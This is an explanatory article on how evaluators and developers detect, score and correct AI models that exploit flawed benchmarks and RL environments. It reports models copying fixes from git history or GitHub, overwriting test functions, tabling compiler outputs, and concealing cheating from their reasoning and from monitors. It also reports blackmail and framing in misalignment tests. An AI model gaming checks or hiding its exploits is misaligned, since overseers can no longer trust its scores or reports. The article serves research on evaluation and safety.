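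Comparing a model's route with the intended solution can reveal shortcuts that a reviewer would not otherwise recognise. But it also flags legitimate solutions that are merely unexpected, such as the simple Python technique that OpenAI accepted. It can also miss copied answers, because a fix taken from a project's git history matches the intended fix exactly. To catch that kind of copying, a reviewer needs to check how the model obtained the fix.

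Hidden tests can catch a program that has the visible answers written into it. But in Gabor and colleagues' experiment, some legitimate programs failed a hidden test because they were slow or missed an edge case, while three of Claude's partial solutions passed every hidden test. A check for altered test files also wrongly flagged six correct solutions because Gemini had deleted the testing script, apparently to tidy up.

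Re-running a model on a repaired task measures what it can do now, but is weak evidence about one earlier attempt. Kouremetis and colleagues compared pairs of runs in which the same model attempted the same challenge without cheating, and the outcome differed in 18.9% of pairs. About 40% of their clean attempts passed, so if changes were equally common in both directions, nearly a quarter of clean passes would fail on a second attempt. Some of the changes may have come from differences in the instructions, but a failed re-run doesn't prove that the first pass was an exploit.

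### The UK study

In July 2026, AISI published the results of using an AI monitor to look for cheating in its cybersecurity tests. It covered five models, with 475 runs each according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
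|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms. It then tested the monitor on examples of cheating that people had found by hand, to estimate how many it missed. Since the monitor may still miss some, AISI describes the rates as lower bounds.

That is reasonable only if false alarms are rare. If the monitor wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs, it would produce more than 20 false alarms per model, and AISI counted only about 37 runs against Mythos Preview. AISI's post gives neither the false-alarm rate nor the miss rate. The test for misses also relies on examples found by people, so it can't measure how well the monitor detects cheating that people overlook.

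The rates count attempts to cheat, most of which may have earned nothing, so they don't mean that 8% to 14% of the scores were false. AISI manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability results and says that, to the best of its knowledge, none includes a successful cheat.

The models' own accounts were poor evidence. They called their cheating wrong less than half the time and often left no sign of it in their written reasoning. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, because the model controls when it writes any, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of unauthorised actions in 40% of its cases. An admission can help an evaluator find the relevant part of a transcript, but a denial proves very little. Relying on admissions would also penalise the models that disclose their cheating most often.

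### How CAISI reviews transcripts

CAISI deliberately began with "overzealous" AI reviewers, which might flag every internet search, for example, or every success that differed from the expected solution. People then read the flagged transcripts and refined the criteria. Flagging too much makes sense for a first pass, because a false alarm only takes a person some time to read, while nobody may ever look again at a transcript the AI reviewer didn't flag.

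CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes the finished system, in which three AI models review each transcript. For each suspected type of cheating, a reviewer gives a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages, so that a person can check them. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5. Reviewers can also mark whether the cheating led directly to the successful solution, which a search for suspicious behaviour doesn't determine.

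Averaging reduces the effect of one reviewer's occasional error. While developing the system, CAISI also used disagreements between reviewers to find criteria that needed clarifying.

CAISI reduced false alarms with two changes. It gave reviewers the intended solutions, because capture-the-flag authors hide flags in many ways and the reviewers had kept mistaking legitimate routes for shortcuts. It also gave the tested models clearer rules. CAISI does not say how much either change helped.

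When violations are rare, CAISI suggests that people find and discard the affected attempts. When they are common, it suggests adding an AI judge that automatically marks affected attempts as failures. The judge must be much more accurate than a reviewer that only flags attempts for human review, because its false alarms lower the score before anyone has checked them.

Researchers from AISI, CAISI, METR and other organisations have since written a joint guide to this kind of work, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026). It recommends that people also read a sample of the transcripts that the reviewer did not flag, because otherwise the evaluator can't estimate how many exploits the reviewer misses. The people checking should ideally not know the reviewer's verdict. The guide also warns that AI reviewers sometimes favour their own outputs or those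 of similar models, and says that evaluators need to validate the system again whenever they change the reviewer model.

### Why one flag in three can be wrong

Even an accurate reviewer makes many false accusations when exploits are uncommon. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 passing runs, of which 100 are exploits. A reviewer that catches 90% of the exploits and wrongly flags 5% of the honest runs will flag 90 exploits and 45 honest runs, so one flag in three is mistaken. The reviewer is wrong much less often about the runs it doesn't flag, since only 10 of those 865 are exploits.

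In general, if *x* is the share of passes that are exploits, *c* the share of exploits caught and *w* the share of honest passes wrongly flagged, then

mistaken share of flags = (1 − *x*)*w* / (*xc* + (1 − *x*)*w*)

The answer depends heavily on *x*. The table keeps the same reviewer and varies only the share of exploits, using the two audits of Cybench as examples. In the last column, a second reviewer, equally accurate and fully independent, must also flag the run.

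| Exploits among passing runs | Flags mistaken, one review | Flags mistaken, both reviews agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% | 23% |
| 3.4% (earlier audit) | 61% | 8% |
| 10% | 33% | 3% |
| 37.1% (Kouremetis and colleagues) | 9% | 1% |

An evaluator can't judge how likely a flag is to be right without some idea of how common exploits are on that benchmark. Hamin and Edelman report successful cheating in 0.1% to 4.8% of logs. These figures are lower bounds and cover all attempts, not only passes. Still, they suggest that on some benchmarks most flags from a reviewer like this would be wrong.

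An evaluator who needs only an accurate overall score can correct for these errors without deciding any single case. If the reviewer flags a share *r* of passes, the estimated share of exploits is (*r* − *w*)/(*c* − *w*). In the example, 13.5% of passes are flagged, so the estimate is (13.5 − 5)/(90 − 5), or 10%. Zeroing every flagged pass would lower a score of 80% to 69.2%, but the corrected estimate of honest passes is 72%. This method works only if the error rates measured during validation also hold for the new model, and it doesn't show which passes were false.

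### Second reviews and appeals

Requiring two reviewers to agree makes mistaken flags rarer, but it means more exploits are missed. In the example, both reviewers flag 81 of the 100 exploits, while a single reviewer flags 90.

The benefit of a second reviewer shrinks if both reviewers make the same mistakes. If the second also wrongly flags half of the 45 honest runs that the first wrongly flagged, the share of mistaken flags falls only from 33% to 22%. High agreement between reviewers doesn't rule out shared mistakes, because the same thing may have misled them both. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and used two AI judges to decide which runs had exploited them. The judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, but the paper also checked their verdicts against human annotations, which is better evidence that the verdicts were right than agreement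 between the judges.

A second review is more useful if it works differently from the first, for example if a person follows an AI reviewer. Suppose the AI reviewer catches 99 of the 100 exploits but also flags 180 of the 900 honest runs. A person then reads only those 279 transcripts instead of all 1,000, and confirms 95% of the exploits but also wrongly confirms 2% of the honest runs. That leaves about 94 correct findings and four mistaken ones, which is better on both counts than the single reviewer.

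An appeal can add evidence that no reviewer had. The submitter may be able to explain an unusual method or point out that the agent never used a file it opened. Suppose submitters appeal all 135 of the single reviewer's flags, and the appeals clear 80% of the honest runs but also 10% of the exploits. Of the 90 findings that remain, nine are mistaken, so the error rate falls from a third to a tenth. Terminal-Bench's submitters can contest findings. Where a third party tests a model, the developer can do so only if the evaluator shares the relevant transcript. Appeals don't catch exploits that the reviewer missed, because submitters don't contest a pass.

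### Zeroing one attempt or removing an entry

How sure an evaluator needs to be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If wrongly overturning a result does *A* units of harm and wrongly leaving it does *B*, the evaluator should overturn it when the probability of an exploit is above *A*/(*A* + *B*). When the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%, so a single flag from the example, with a 67% chance of being right, is enough to change one attempt's score to zero. It would still be sensible for a person to read the transcript first, since that takes little effort.

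Wrongly removing an entry does much more damage, because the company loses every point it earned and readers will probably conclude that it cheated. If this does 19 times as much harm as wrongly keeping an entry, the threshold for removal rises to 95%.

To remove an entry, an evaluator also needs evidence that the whole entry is unreliable. A flag on one attempt may show only that the model copied one answer. The solutions stored in OB-1's program file were evidence against the whole entry, and people could inspect the file without relying on an AI reviewer's judgment.

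False alarms also accumulate across an entry. The leader on Terminal-Bench 2.1 passed about 373 of its 445 attempts. If all of those passes were legitimate, a reviewer with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 19 of them. Changing those 19 to zeros would lower the entry's score by roughly four points, several times the gap between first and second place. A rule that removed any entry with a flagged attempt would remove nearly every entry. Even if a flag required two such reviewers to agree independently, a legitimate entry of this size would have about a 61% chance of at least one mistaken flag. Evaluators therefore shouldn't remove a large entry over a few flags unless someone has confirmed them and found a cause that affects the rest of the entry.

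### Auditing before release

All these difficulties come from trying to reconstruct what happened in a particular run. In May 2026, Wang, Li and colleagues argued in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* that maintainers should look for exploits before releasing a benchmark. Checking transcripts afterwards is expensive, and it can reveal a flaw only once a model has exploited it. Deshpande and colleagues' results suggest that detectors are also unreliable.

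Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, a system that directs an AI coding agent to attack a benchmark. The agent maps how the scoring works, looks for flaws, and then writes an exploit. The exploit may use only information and actions available to a model during a normal evaluation. If it gets a high score without doing any of the tasks, that proves the benchmark is flawed. Proving that a flaw exists is much easier than proving that an entrant exploited it, and doesn't require accusing anyone.

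BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and MLE-bench. On nine of the ten, its exploits achieved near-perfect scores without solving any tasks.

Repairing the benchmarks was harder. A coding agent's patches mostly stopped the original exploits, but BenchJack often found new ones. One round of patches more than halved the share of hackable tasks on only four benchmarks. Many of the others had design problems that small patches couldn't fix, such as running the agent and the scorer in the same environment. On the four better-designed benchmarks, up to three rounds of attack and repair reduced the share of hackable tasks from nearly 100% to below 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

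A result of zero means that BenchJack could not find another exploit. A stronger model might still find one, and someone could publish the answers after the audit. The system that guided the repairs also tested them, so an attack by a different system would be a stronger check.

An audit can't establish which existing scores are false. BenchJack could exploit nearly every task on SWE-bench Verified, but Hamin and Edelman found successful cheating on that benchmark in only a fraction of 1% of CAISI's logs. An evaluator who struck out every score on a hackable benchmark would discard many legitimate results. The audit's list of flaws is still useful for old results, because reviewers can check the transcripts for signs that a model exploited them.

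Evaluators can also intervene during a run. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after agents took action against real people outside their task. Before resuming, it tightened internet access, reassessed how it designs its tests and began monitoring them in real time. AISI made these changes for security, but the same monitoring could let an evaluator stop a run that exploits a flawed task before it produces a score.

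## Withdrawing a reward during training

An evaluator can correct a leaderboard entry at any time, but correcting a reward in reinforcement learning works only until the algorithm has used it to adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. Engineers can't simply subtract a bad update later. The adjusted model produced the next round of attempts, and those attempts determined the next update, so everything that followed depends partly on the mistake. What an engineer can still do depends on when they find the exploit:

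- Before the update, they can change the reward, so that the model never learns from the false one.
- If the system has stored the attempt for later training, they can correct or delete the stored copy. This changes future updates but not past ones.
- After the update, they can return to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights from before the model learned the exploit. They lose whatever else it has learned since.
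- They can also keep the current weights, repair the environment and continue training.

### One group of eight attempts

In a common training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model makes several attempts at the same task, and the algorithm compares them with each other. It gives each attempt an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

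A positive advantage makes the model more likely to repeat the steps in that attempt, and a negative one makes it less likely to. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) tests this method with groups of eight.

Suppose a group of eight contains two honest passes, two exploits and four failures. A pass normally earns 1 and a failure 0. If the engineer changes the exploits' rewards to zero, the group's mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and its standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. An honest pass then has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ 1.73. The other treatments work the same way:

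| Treatment of the exploits | Honest passes | Exploits | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the reward of 1 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Change it to 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Change it to −1 | +1.41 | −1.41 | 0 |
| Drop the attempts | +1.41 | none | −0.71 |

Keeping the reward reinforces the exploit as strongly as honest work. Over time, the model may well come to favor the exploit, which can also succeed on tasks the model can't solve.

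Zeroing pushes the model away from the exploit, but no harder than from an honest attempt that failed. It also strengthens the push towards honest passes, because fewer attempts in the group now earn the reward. A penalty of −1 makes exploiting worse than failing and gives honest failures no push in either direction. A harsher penalty can backfire. At −4, the group's mean falls so far that failures get an advantage of +0.39, which reinforces them, while the advantage of an honest pass shrinks to +0.91.

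If the exploits are dropped, the model learns only from the other six attempts. It moves towards the honest passes and away from the failures, and gets no direct signal about the exploit.

The choice matters even more on tasks that the model can't solve honestly. Suppose the group has two exploits and six failures. Keeping the rewards gives each exploit an advantage of +1.73. Zeroing them makes all eight rewards equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Dropping the exploits has the same result. Only the penalty discourages the exploit, giving each one an advantage of −1.73, but it also gives each failure +0.58.

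Developers vary the formula. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. With this version, zeroing gives honest passes +0.75 and everything else −0.25, the same three-to-one ratio.

On most of its coding tasks, Xiaomi withdraws rewards for exploits before the update. An AI grader reads all the attempts in a group together and sets an attempt's reward to zero if it confirms that the attempt relied on a leaked answer. The system then recalculates the group's mean and every advantage, which gives the honest passes the stronger push shown in the table. The share of attempts with confirmed exploits stayed below 2% throughout training. With 25,088 attempts per batch, that still allows up to about 500 confirmed exploits in each, plus any the grader missed.

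*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar check, in which a judge model examines submissions that pass the tests and gives successful exploits zero reward.

### What happens when the judge misses some

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that engineers can't tell from training records alone which rewarded answers were exploits. The records contain the attempts and the scorer's verdicts, which are consistent with different sets of answers being correct. Engineers therefore need outside evidence, such as a judge model's assessments, but judge models also make mistakes.

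Catching only some exploits can make training reinforce the rest more strongly. If a judge zeroes only one of the two exploits in the group of eight, the other counts as one of three passes and gets +1.29, instead of the +1.00 it would have had if nobody had checked. Over many groups, training therefore favours whatever kind of exploit the judge tends to miss. This happened in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), where a model trained with an imperfect monitor to penalise or filter exploits went on exploiting, almost exclusively in ways the monitor couldn't detect.

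Zeroing discourages an exploit only if the exploit's average reward falls below the group's average. Suppose the judge catches a share *c* of exploits at random, so that an exploit earns 1 − *c* on average. Over many groups like the one above, the average reward is 0.25 + 0.25(1 − *c*), so the judge must catch more than two thirds of exploits. With a penalty of −1 instead of zeroing, the threshold falls to one third. On a hard task that the model solves honestly 5% of the time, zeroing requires the judge to catch about 95% of exploits while they are still rare. Dropping never directly discourages the exploit, however good the judge is, because caught exploits have no effect and missed ones still earn a full reward.

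*Steering RL Training* tested both approaches on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, trained for 200 steps on programming problems. A loophole in the environment let the model's code overwrite the function that tested it. With no intervention, the trained models used the exploit in about 79% of evaluation attempts. The researchers compared dropping flagged attempts with what they called a penalty. It subtracted the reward for a correct answer, so a flagged exploit earned the same reward as a wrong answer, as it does under zeroing.

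With a perfect detector, zeroing flagged attempts cut the exploit rate to about 0%, and dropping them cut it to 0.9%. The difference was larger with imperfect detectors. Across all the experiments, the exploit rate rose above 20% in four runs that dropped attempts and in one that zeroed them.

When zeroing failed, an exploit still earned more on average than a wrong answer. The detector was 90% accurate. A successful exploit earned 3.5 if missed and 0.5 if caught, so its average reward was 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8. A wrong answer earned 0.5, for correct formatting. The researchers calculated that raising the penalty from 3 to 4 would have lowered the exploit's average reward to −0.1.

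A larger penalty also does more damage when the judge wrongly flags an honest attempt. Zeroing an honest pass pushes the model away from good code, while dropping it only wastes the attempt. At the same level of detector accuracy, models trained with dropping scored 2.3 points higher on programming. This favors dropping when false alarms are the main problem. But if the judge flags too many attempts, dropping them can leave so few to learn from that a handful of missed exploits dominates the update, as happened in at least one run.

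### Stored attempts and earlier checkpoints

Large training systems often generate new attempts while earlier ones are still waiting to be used. An engineer can correct the reward for a waiting attempt only briefly, because attempts from an outdated version of the model are less useful for training. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Poolside, sets the maximum age at 10 model updates. A week-long human review would probably finish too late.

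Engineers have more time if they plan to reuse attempts as examples for the model to imitate. Xiaomi collected exploits from early experiments and had the model reflect on its faulty reasoning, rewrite that step, and continue honestly. It included the rewritten attempts in a later model's training and reports that they improved alignment, but gives no figure. Unlike a reward of zero, a rewritten example shows the model what to do at the point where it went wrong.

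Returning to a checkpoint from before the exploit is the most thorough correction. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) combined this with filtering. A small Qwen model trained on maths problems with a loophole had a true accuracy of 5.7%, compared with 48.4% for a model trained without the loophole. The researchers went back to step 10, before the model was exploiting almost every task. They sampled new attempts, kept those with correct final answers, filtered out suspected exploits and trained on the rest. This reduced the exploiting and improved true accuracy.

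Going back to step 10 discards very little training. In a run that has used thousands of processors for weeks, an engineer would have to weigh the exploit against the legitimate learning that a rollback would erase. The engineer also needs to know when the exploit began. In the Qwen3-4B experiment it took 80 to 100 steps to become established, so a checkpoint from halfway through the run might already have been affected. Unless the engineer closes the loophole before resuming, the model will probably learn the exploit again.

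### Repairing the environment and continuing

Developers' technical reports describe repairs in much more detail than rollbacks. In an experiment in Xiaomi's earlier *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), a model tried to read future git history more often as it trained on uncleaned environments. Xiaomi then removed the leak from its own training environments and checked repeatedly that its model wasn't exploiting them. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models copied answers from git history, leftover build files and duplicate source folders during early training. Its developers deleted all three and protected the test files from changes.

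Repairing the task has a big advantage over using a judge, because nobody has to detect the old exploit any more. An attempt that uses the exploit fails, and if other attempts in the group pass, the training algorithm automatically makes the exploit less likely. But the repair doesn't undo what the model has already learned, including any general habit of looking for answers.

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account in *Avalon-M1*. They trained a model across 147 environments, audited its attempts every one to three days, and made 305 fixes to 114 environment repositories during the run. When they closed one route, the model often found another. After they removed future commits from one set of coding tasks, the model downloaded the project or the fix from GitHub instead in 24 of 66 audited attempts. Those attempts earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with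 0.05 for the others, so training would have strongly reinforced the new exploit.

Another task was to build a compiler. One agent instead used an existing compiler to record the right outputs for the public test programs in a table. The environment renamed variables and changed the spacing to catch this, but the agent's table ignored both changes. It matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289. Zarov and colleagues concluded that a complete fix requires new test programs for every build.

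Repairs can cause their own errors, for example by blocking honest work. Zarov and colleagues warn that if an environment wrongly returns a zero, the algorithm trains on it as a real failure. Discarding an attempt that crashed for technical reasons is safer than scoring it.

Some developers look for exploits in advance, as BenchJack does for benchmarks. Before training MiMo-V2.6, Xiaomi had an AI agent attack the environments and kept repairing them until the agent found no more exploits. The agent uncovered many exploits that Xiaomi hadn't seen in training. Xiaomi still audited attempts during training, since a model may learn new exploits as it improves.

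### Poolside's Laguna M.1

Poolside discovered an exploit after noticing a suspiciously high score. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, reports that the SWE-Bench Pro score of the company's Laguna M.1 model rose 20% over a weekend during training. The new score of about 64% would have put it first on the leaderboard, above much larger models. Other benchmarks showed no such jump, so the team suspected reward hacking.

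The model had been searching the git history for the commits that fixed each bug. Poolside removed the later history from the benchmark's environments and sent repairs to the maintainers. After reading more transcripts, the team found that agents also looked for the original projects on GitHub. Blocking GitHub helped on the SWE-bench family of benchmarks, but agents then tried web archives, package registries and other code-hosting sites. Adams and colleagues concluded that repairing benchmarks could not fully solve the problem while agents had internet access.

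They also added an instruction not to copy solutions from the web or from elsewhere in the project's history. On a checkpoint especially prone to exploits, this reduced copying but did not eliminate it. In their view, telling the model the rule also made it fair to penalise the model for breaking it.

These repairs corrected the measurement, but they didn't change the weights of a model that had already learned to search for answers. Adams and colleagues do not say whether Poolside abandoned the run, returned to an earlier checkpoint or continued. The released Laguna M.1 scored 49.2% on SWE-Bench Pro with the repaired environments. The 15-point difference from the weekend score doesn't measure the exploit's effect, because the two scores may come from different versions of the model. Poolside checked the released model's evaluation attempts with an AI judge and by hand, and found no significant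 reward hacking.

Poolside was lucky that the exploit was so obvious. If the same habit had added only two points, the team might have taken the gain for ordinary progress.

### Training only on honest solutions

Removing every exploited attempt may not remove the tendency to exploit. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, published in 2025, tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Each programming problem came with test cases, one of which was wrong. The model could pass the wrong test only by writing a special case for it, which the researchers counted as an exploit.

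The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases, and warned that it would not be rewarded otherwise. It exploited the tests 28% of the time.
2. They sampled ten solutions per problem and selected honest ones. An AI judge filtered out any remaining exploits, and a researcher found and removed two or three that the judge had missed. This left 146 honest examples.
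3. They trained one copy of the model on these examples with the original instruction, and another copy without it.
4. They tested both copies on new problems of the same kind.

The copy trained with the instruction exploited less than before, while the copy trained without it exploited more, even though it had learned only from honest solutions.

The reasoning before the solutions is the likely explanation. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the examples, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In one example, the task was to return the smallest of three numbers, and a test expected 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model considered adding a condition to satisfy the test, then wrote the correct function. Training on that example without the instruction teaches the model to consider adding special cases when nobody has asked for them.

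The examples also made GPT-4o exploit more, but they made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already exploited a lot, do so less. In every model, though, training without the instruction led to more exploiting than training with it. The researchers did not test training on the solutions without the reasoning, which would have been the best check of their explanation.

This is weaker evidence against dropping exploited attempts than it may seem. The model learned by imitating examples, not from rewards, and the harmful effect appeared only when the instructions changed between generating the examples and training on them. In ordinary reinforcement learning the instructions stay the same, which is closer to how the copy that improved was trained. The researchers say this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models exploit tasks. The result matters most for engineers who reuse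 stored attempts. If the original instructions encouraged exploits, filtering by outcome alone may not make those attempts safe to train on under different instructions.

The Qwen3-4B experiment provides more direct evidence about dropping. Some attempts overwrote the test function but also solved the problem correctly, so even the perfect detector did not flag them. When the researchers dropped only the successful exploits, these attempts kept earning rewards and became more common, and a few real exploits followed. Zeroing the successful exploits largely prevented this, probably because it also discouraged overwriting the function, which both kinds of attempt did. Engineers who drop exploits should therefore track how often the model attempts them, including on tasks it then solves honestly.

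## What models learn from each policy

A model rewarded for exploiting a flawed task may start looking for loopholes in other tasks. In some experiments, such models have also behaved badly in situations that involve no tests or scores. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly much more widely. Where this happens, keeping or withdrawing the reward affects the model's general behaviour as well as its benchmark result.

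Researchers have rewarded exploits, penalised them, permitted them and trained models on texts about them. The results apply directly to training models, but only by inference to public scores, because a benchmark maintainer who lets a published score stand doesn't change any model's weights.

### When exploits keep their reward

Anthropic published the best-known experiment of this kind in November 2025. MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models with RL on the company's own coding environments, some of which had loopholes. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models that learned to exploit the loopholes reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and tried to undermine human oversight. Anthropic found in August 2026 that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour, according to the Ukrainian news report *Агенти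 OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026).

Outsiders can't retrain Claude or inspect Anthropic's environments, so two groups rebuilt the November experiment with open models. Jose and Stastny, affiliated with the safety organisation Redwood Research, trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems whose tests expected wrong answers. The prompt hinted at exploits, such as ending the program before any test could run. They trained other copies of the model in a version of the environment with the loopholes closed.

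The researchers then tested the models on situations unrelated to the training. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that would detect misaligned AI. In another, it worked as a trading assistant and could frame a human colleague for breaking financial rules, which would lead the firm to expand the AI's role. Each model's misalignment score, from 0 to 1, was an average over these tests and eight ratings of simulated conversations.

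By the end of training, the models that had learned the exploits used them nearly 100% of the time. Their misalignment scores rose as they learned, ending between 0.25 and 0.36 across the five runs. Runs that never learned to exploit showed no such rise, and training on the repaired environment led to less misalignment. The rewarded exploits, rather than RL in general, therefore probably caused the misalignment. But the experiment covered only one model in one environment, and the judge was another AI model.

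Golechha, Black and Bloom at AISI got a weaker result in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). They trained four open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families on programming tasks with three loopholes. The prompt described the exploits and asked the models not to use them, but all four learned to use them under most training settings. The most misaligned models misbehaved only 4% to 6.4% of the time, averaged over six tests. GPT-OSS-120B barely differed from a copy trained with the loopholes closed.

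In a second version, the models learned about the exploits from synthetic documents instead of from the prompt. One small Olmo model averaged 12.8%, mostly because of a single test in which it framed the human colleague 65% of the time.

Scoring may explain part of the difference between the two groups. Golechha and colleagues found that the original judges had sometimes counted gibberish or confusion as misalignment, so they wrote a stricter rubric. The models and tasks also differed. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, another independent experiment, found that models could learn to exploit rewards without becoming egregiously misaligned. Rewarding exploits can evidently make a model worse in general, but it doesn't do so reliably, and nobody has established which features of training determine whether it does.

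### Learning to please the grader

A model could also learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward, even when its users or developers want something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and an honest one behave the same way whenever the grader rewards honesty.

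The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety company Apollo Research, separated the two cases as follows:

1. They took two copies of the same model.
2. They trained one copy on synthetic documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.
3. They gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest with its supervisor.
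4. They compared how often the two copies broke the promise.

They did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both from a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise when grader rewards completion | Broke promise when grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

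The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it read any of the documents, so its behaviour changed little when it learned that graders reward completion, but a great deal when it learned that they reward honesty.

Højmark and colleagues also tested the models on harmless preferences, such as which style of loop to write. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, though the trend varied between evaluations. When the conflict was between two parties other than the grader, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little. This suggests that the models had become more responsive to graders, not just more obedient to whatever the documents described.

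The o3 results don't isolate the effect of exploits, because the late version had also received more training of every other kind. A comparison using the open model gpt-oss-120b comes closer. Changing what the grader supposedly preferred shifted the unmodified model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, compared with 86 points for a version trained to exploit tests. If that holds for other models, leaving rewards for exploits in place teaches a model to treat the grader's approval as the goal.

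Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, studied ordinary RL training through models' behaviour. They built eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding, where a model could score well by unintended means. In one, a customer service agent has to give every customer a link for rating its performance, but can raise its ratings by withholding the link from angry customers. In another, the agent has to summarise an article whose file is empty, and a checking program accepts any text in the right format.

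The researchers compared four pairs of open models, one from before and one from after RL training in reasoning. The later model exploited the tasks more in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Much of the training consisted of maths and coding, so the models may have been repeating exploits that had earned rewards there.

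The later models may also be more capable. Some of the earlier models struggled to get far enough in the data-entry task to cheat at it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had no access to the training records of the leading models they tested, and say they can't tell how much of the cheating came from rewarded exploits and how much from the style of reasoning that RL teaches.

A model can also know how to exploit a task without being inclined to do it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes fine-tuning two open models on examples of exploits and then testing them on 13 new types. Both models found about 35% of the exploits when asked to look for them. Without that request, GPT-OSS 20B still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen 3 32B did so in fewer than 5%. An evaluator who tests only what a model does unprompted could miss that Qwen had learned to find exploits.

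### When exploits cost the model reward

Large enough penalties have reduced exploiting in several experiments. *HACKTRACE* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for signs of cheating while a model writes code, then gives each attempt a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The training system multiplies this score by a chosen weight and subtracts the result from the reward.

Cheating by Qwen3-8B fell to between 1% and 5% with penalty weights of 2 and 10. It was still 30% to 39% at a weight of 1, and 81% at 0.5, because a detected exploit could still earn more than an honest failure. The strong penalties also raised the share of attempts that passed hidden tests honestly to 16% or 17%, from between 3% and 6% without a penalty. Without a penalty, 95.9% of passes by the larger Qwen3-14B involved cheating, compared with 4.0% at a weight of 10.

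*Countdown-Code* (2026) found that the benefit of a penalty could carry over to tasks unlike those in training. Increasing the penalty for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cut its exploit rate from 38% to 15% on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and from 14% to 3% on a set of LeetCode problems. The model had therefore learned something more general than to avoid one loophole, though it did not stop exploiting tasks entirely.

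*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) weakened the training signal from exploits instead of subtracting a fixed amount of reward. This substantially reduced exploiting in Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B while their coding performance recovered. The researchers measured exploiting with the loophole still open, so the low rates reflect the models' behavior rather than restrictions in the environment.

For work that no program can check, such as creative writing, developers often use a reward model, a separate AI system trained to predict which responses people prefer. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a system that watches for new exploits during training on creative writing and clinical counselling, and adds a penalty for each kind it discovers. This produced better, less formulaic responses than the reward model alone. Retraining the reward model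 on the discovered exploits did not stop the reward hacking. Because the system adds a penalty only after it discovers an exploit, it can't prevent the first occurrence.

Penalties that depend on imperfect detection can also teach a model to conceal its exploits instead of giving them up.

### Announcing the penalty in advance

An evaluator can tell a finished model that cheating won't count, but can't change its training rewards. In the Cybench study described earlier, Kouremetis and colleagues gave such instructions to all 22 models. In one set, they told the model to solve the challenge legitimately and not search for the answer. In a harsher set, they listed the prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure.

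The cheating rate fell from 33.0% with no instruction to 8.5% with the harshest one. Even then, eight models passed some challenges by cheating, and four cheated more under one of the warnings than without it. Cheating also shifted from searching the web towards probing the test infrastructure.

This is the closest available test of how models respond to an announced policy of overturning scores. But the harsh instructions also explained much more clearly what counted as cheating, so the test doesn't show that the models were responding to the penalty.

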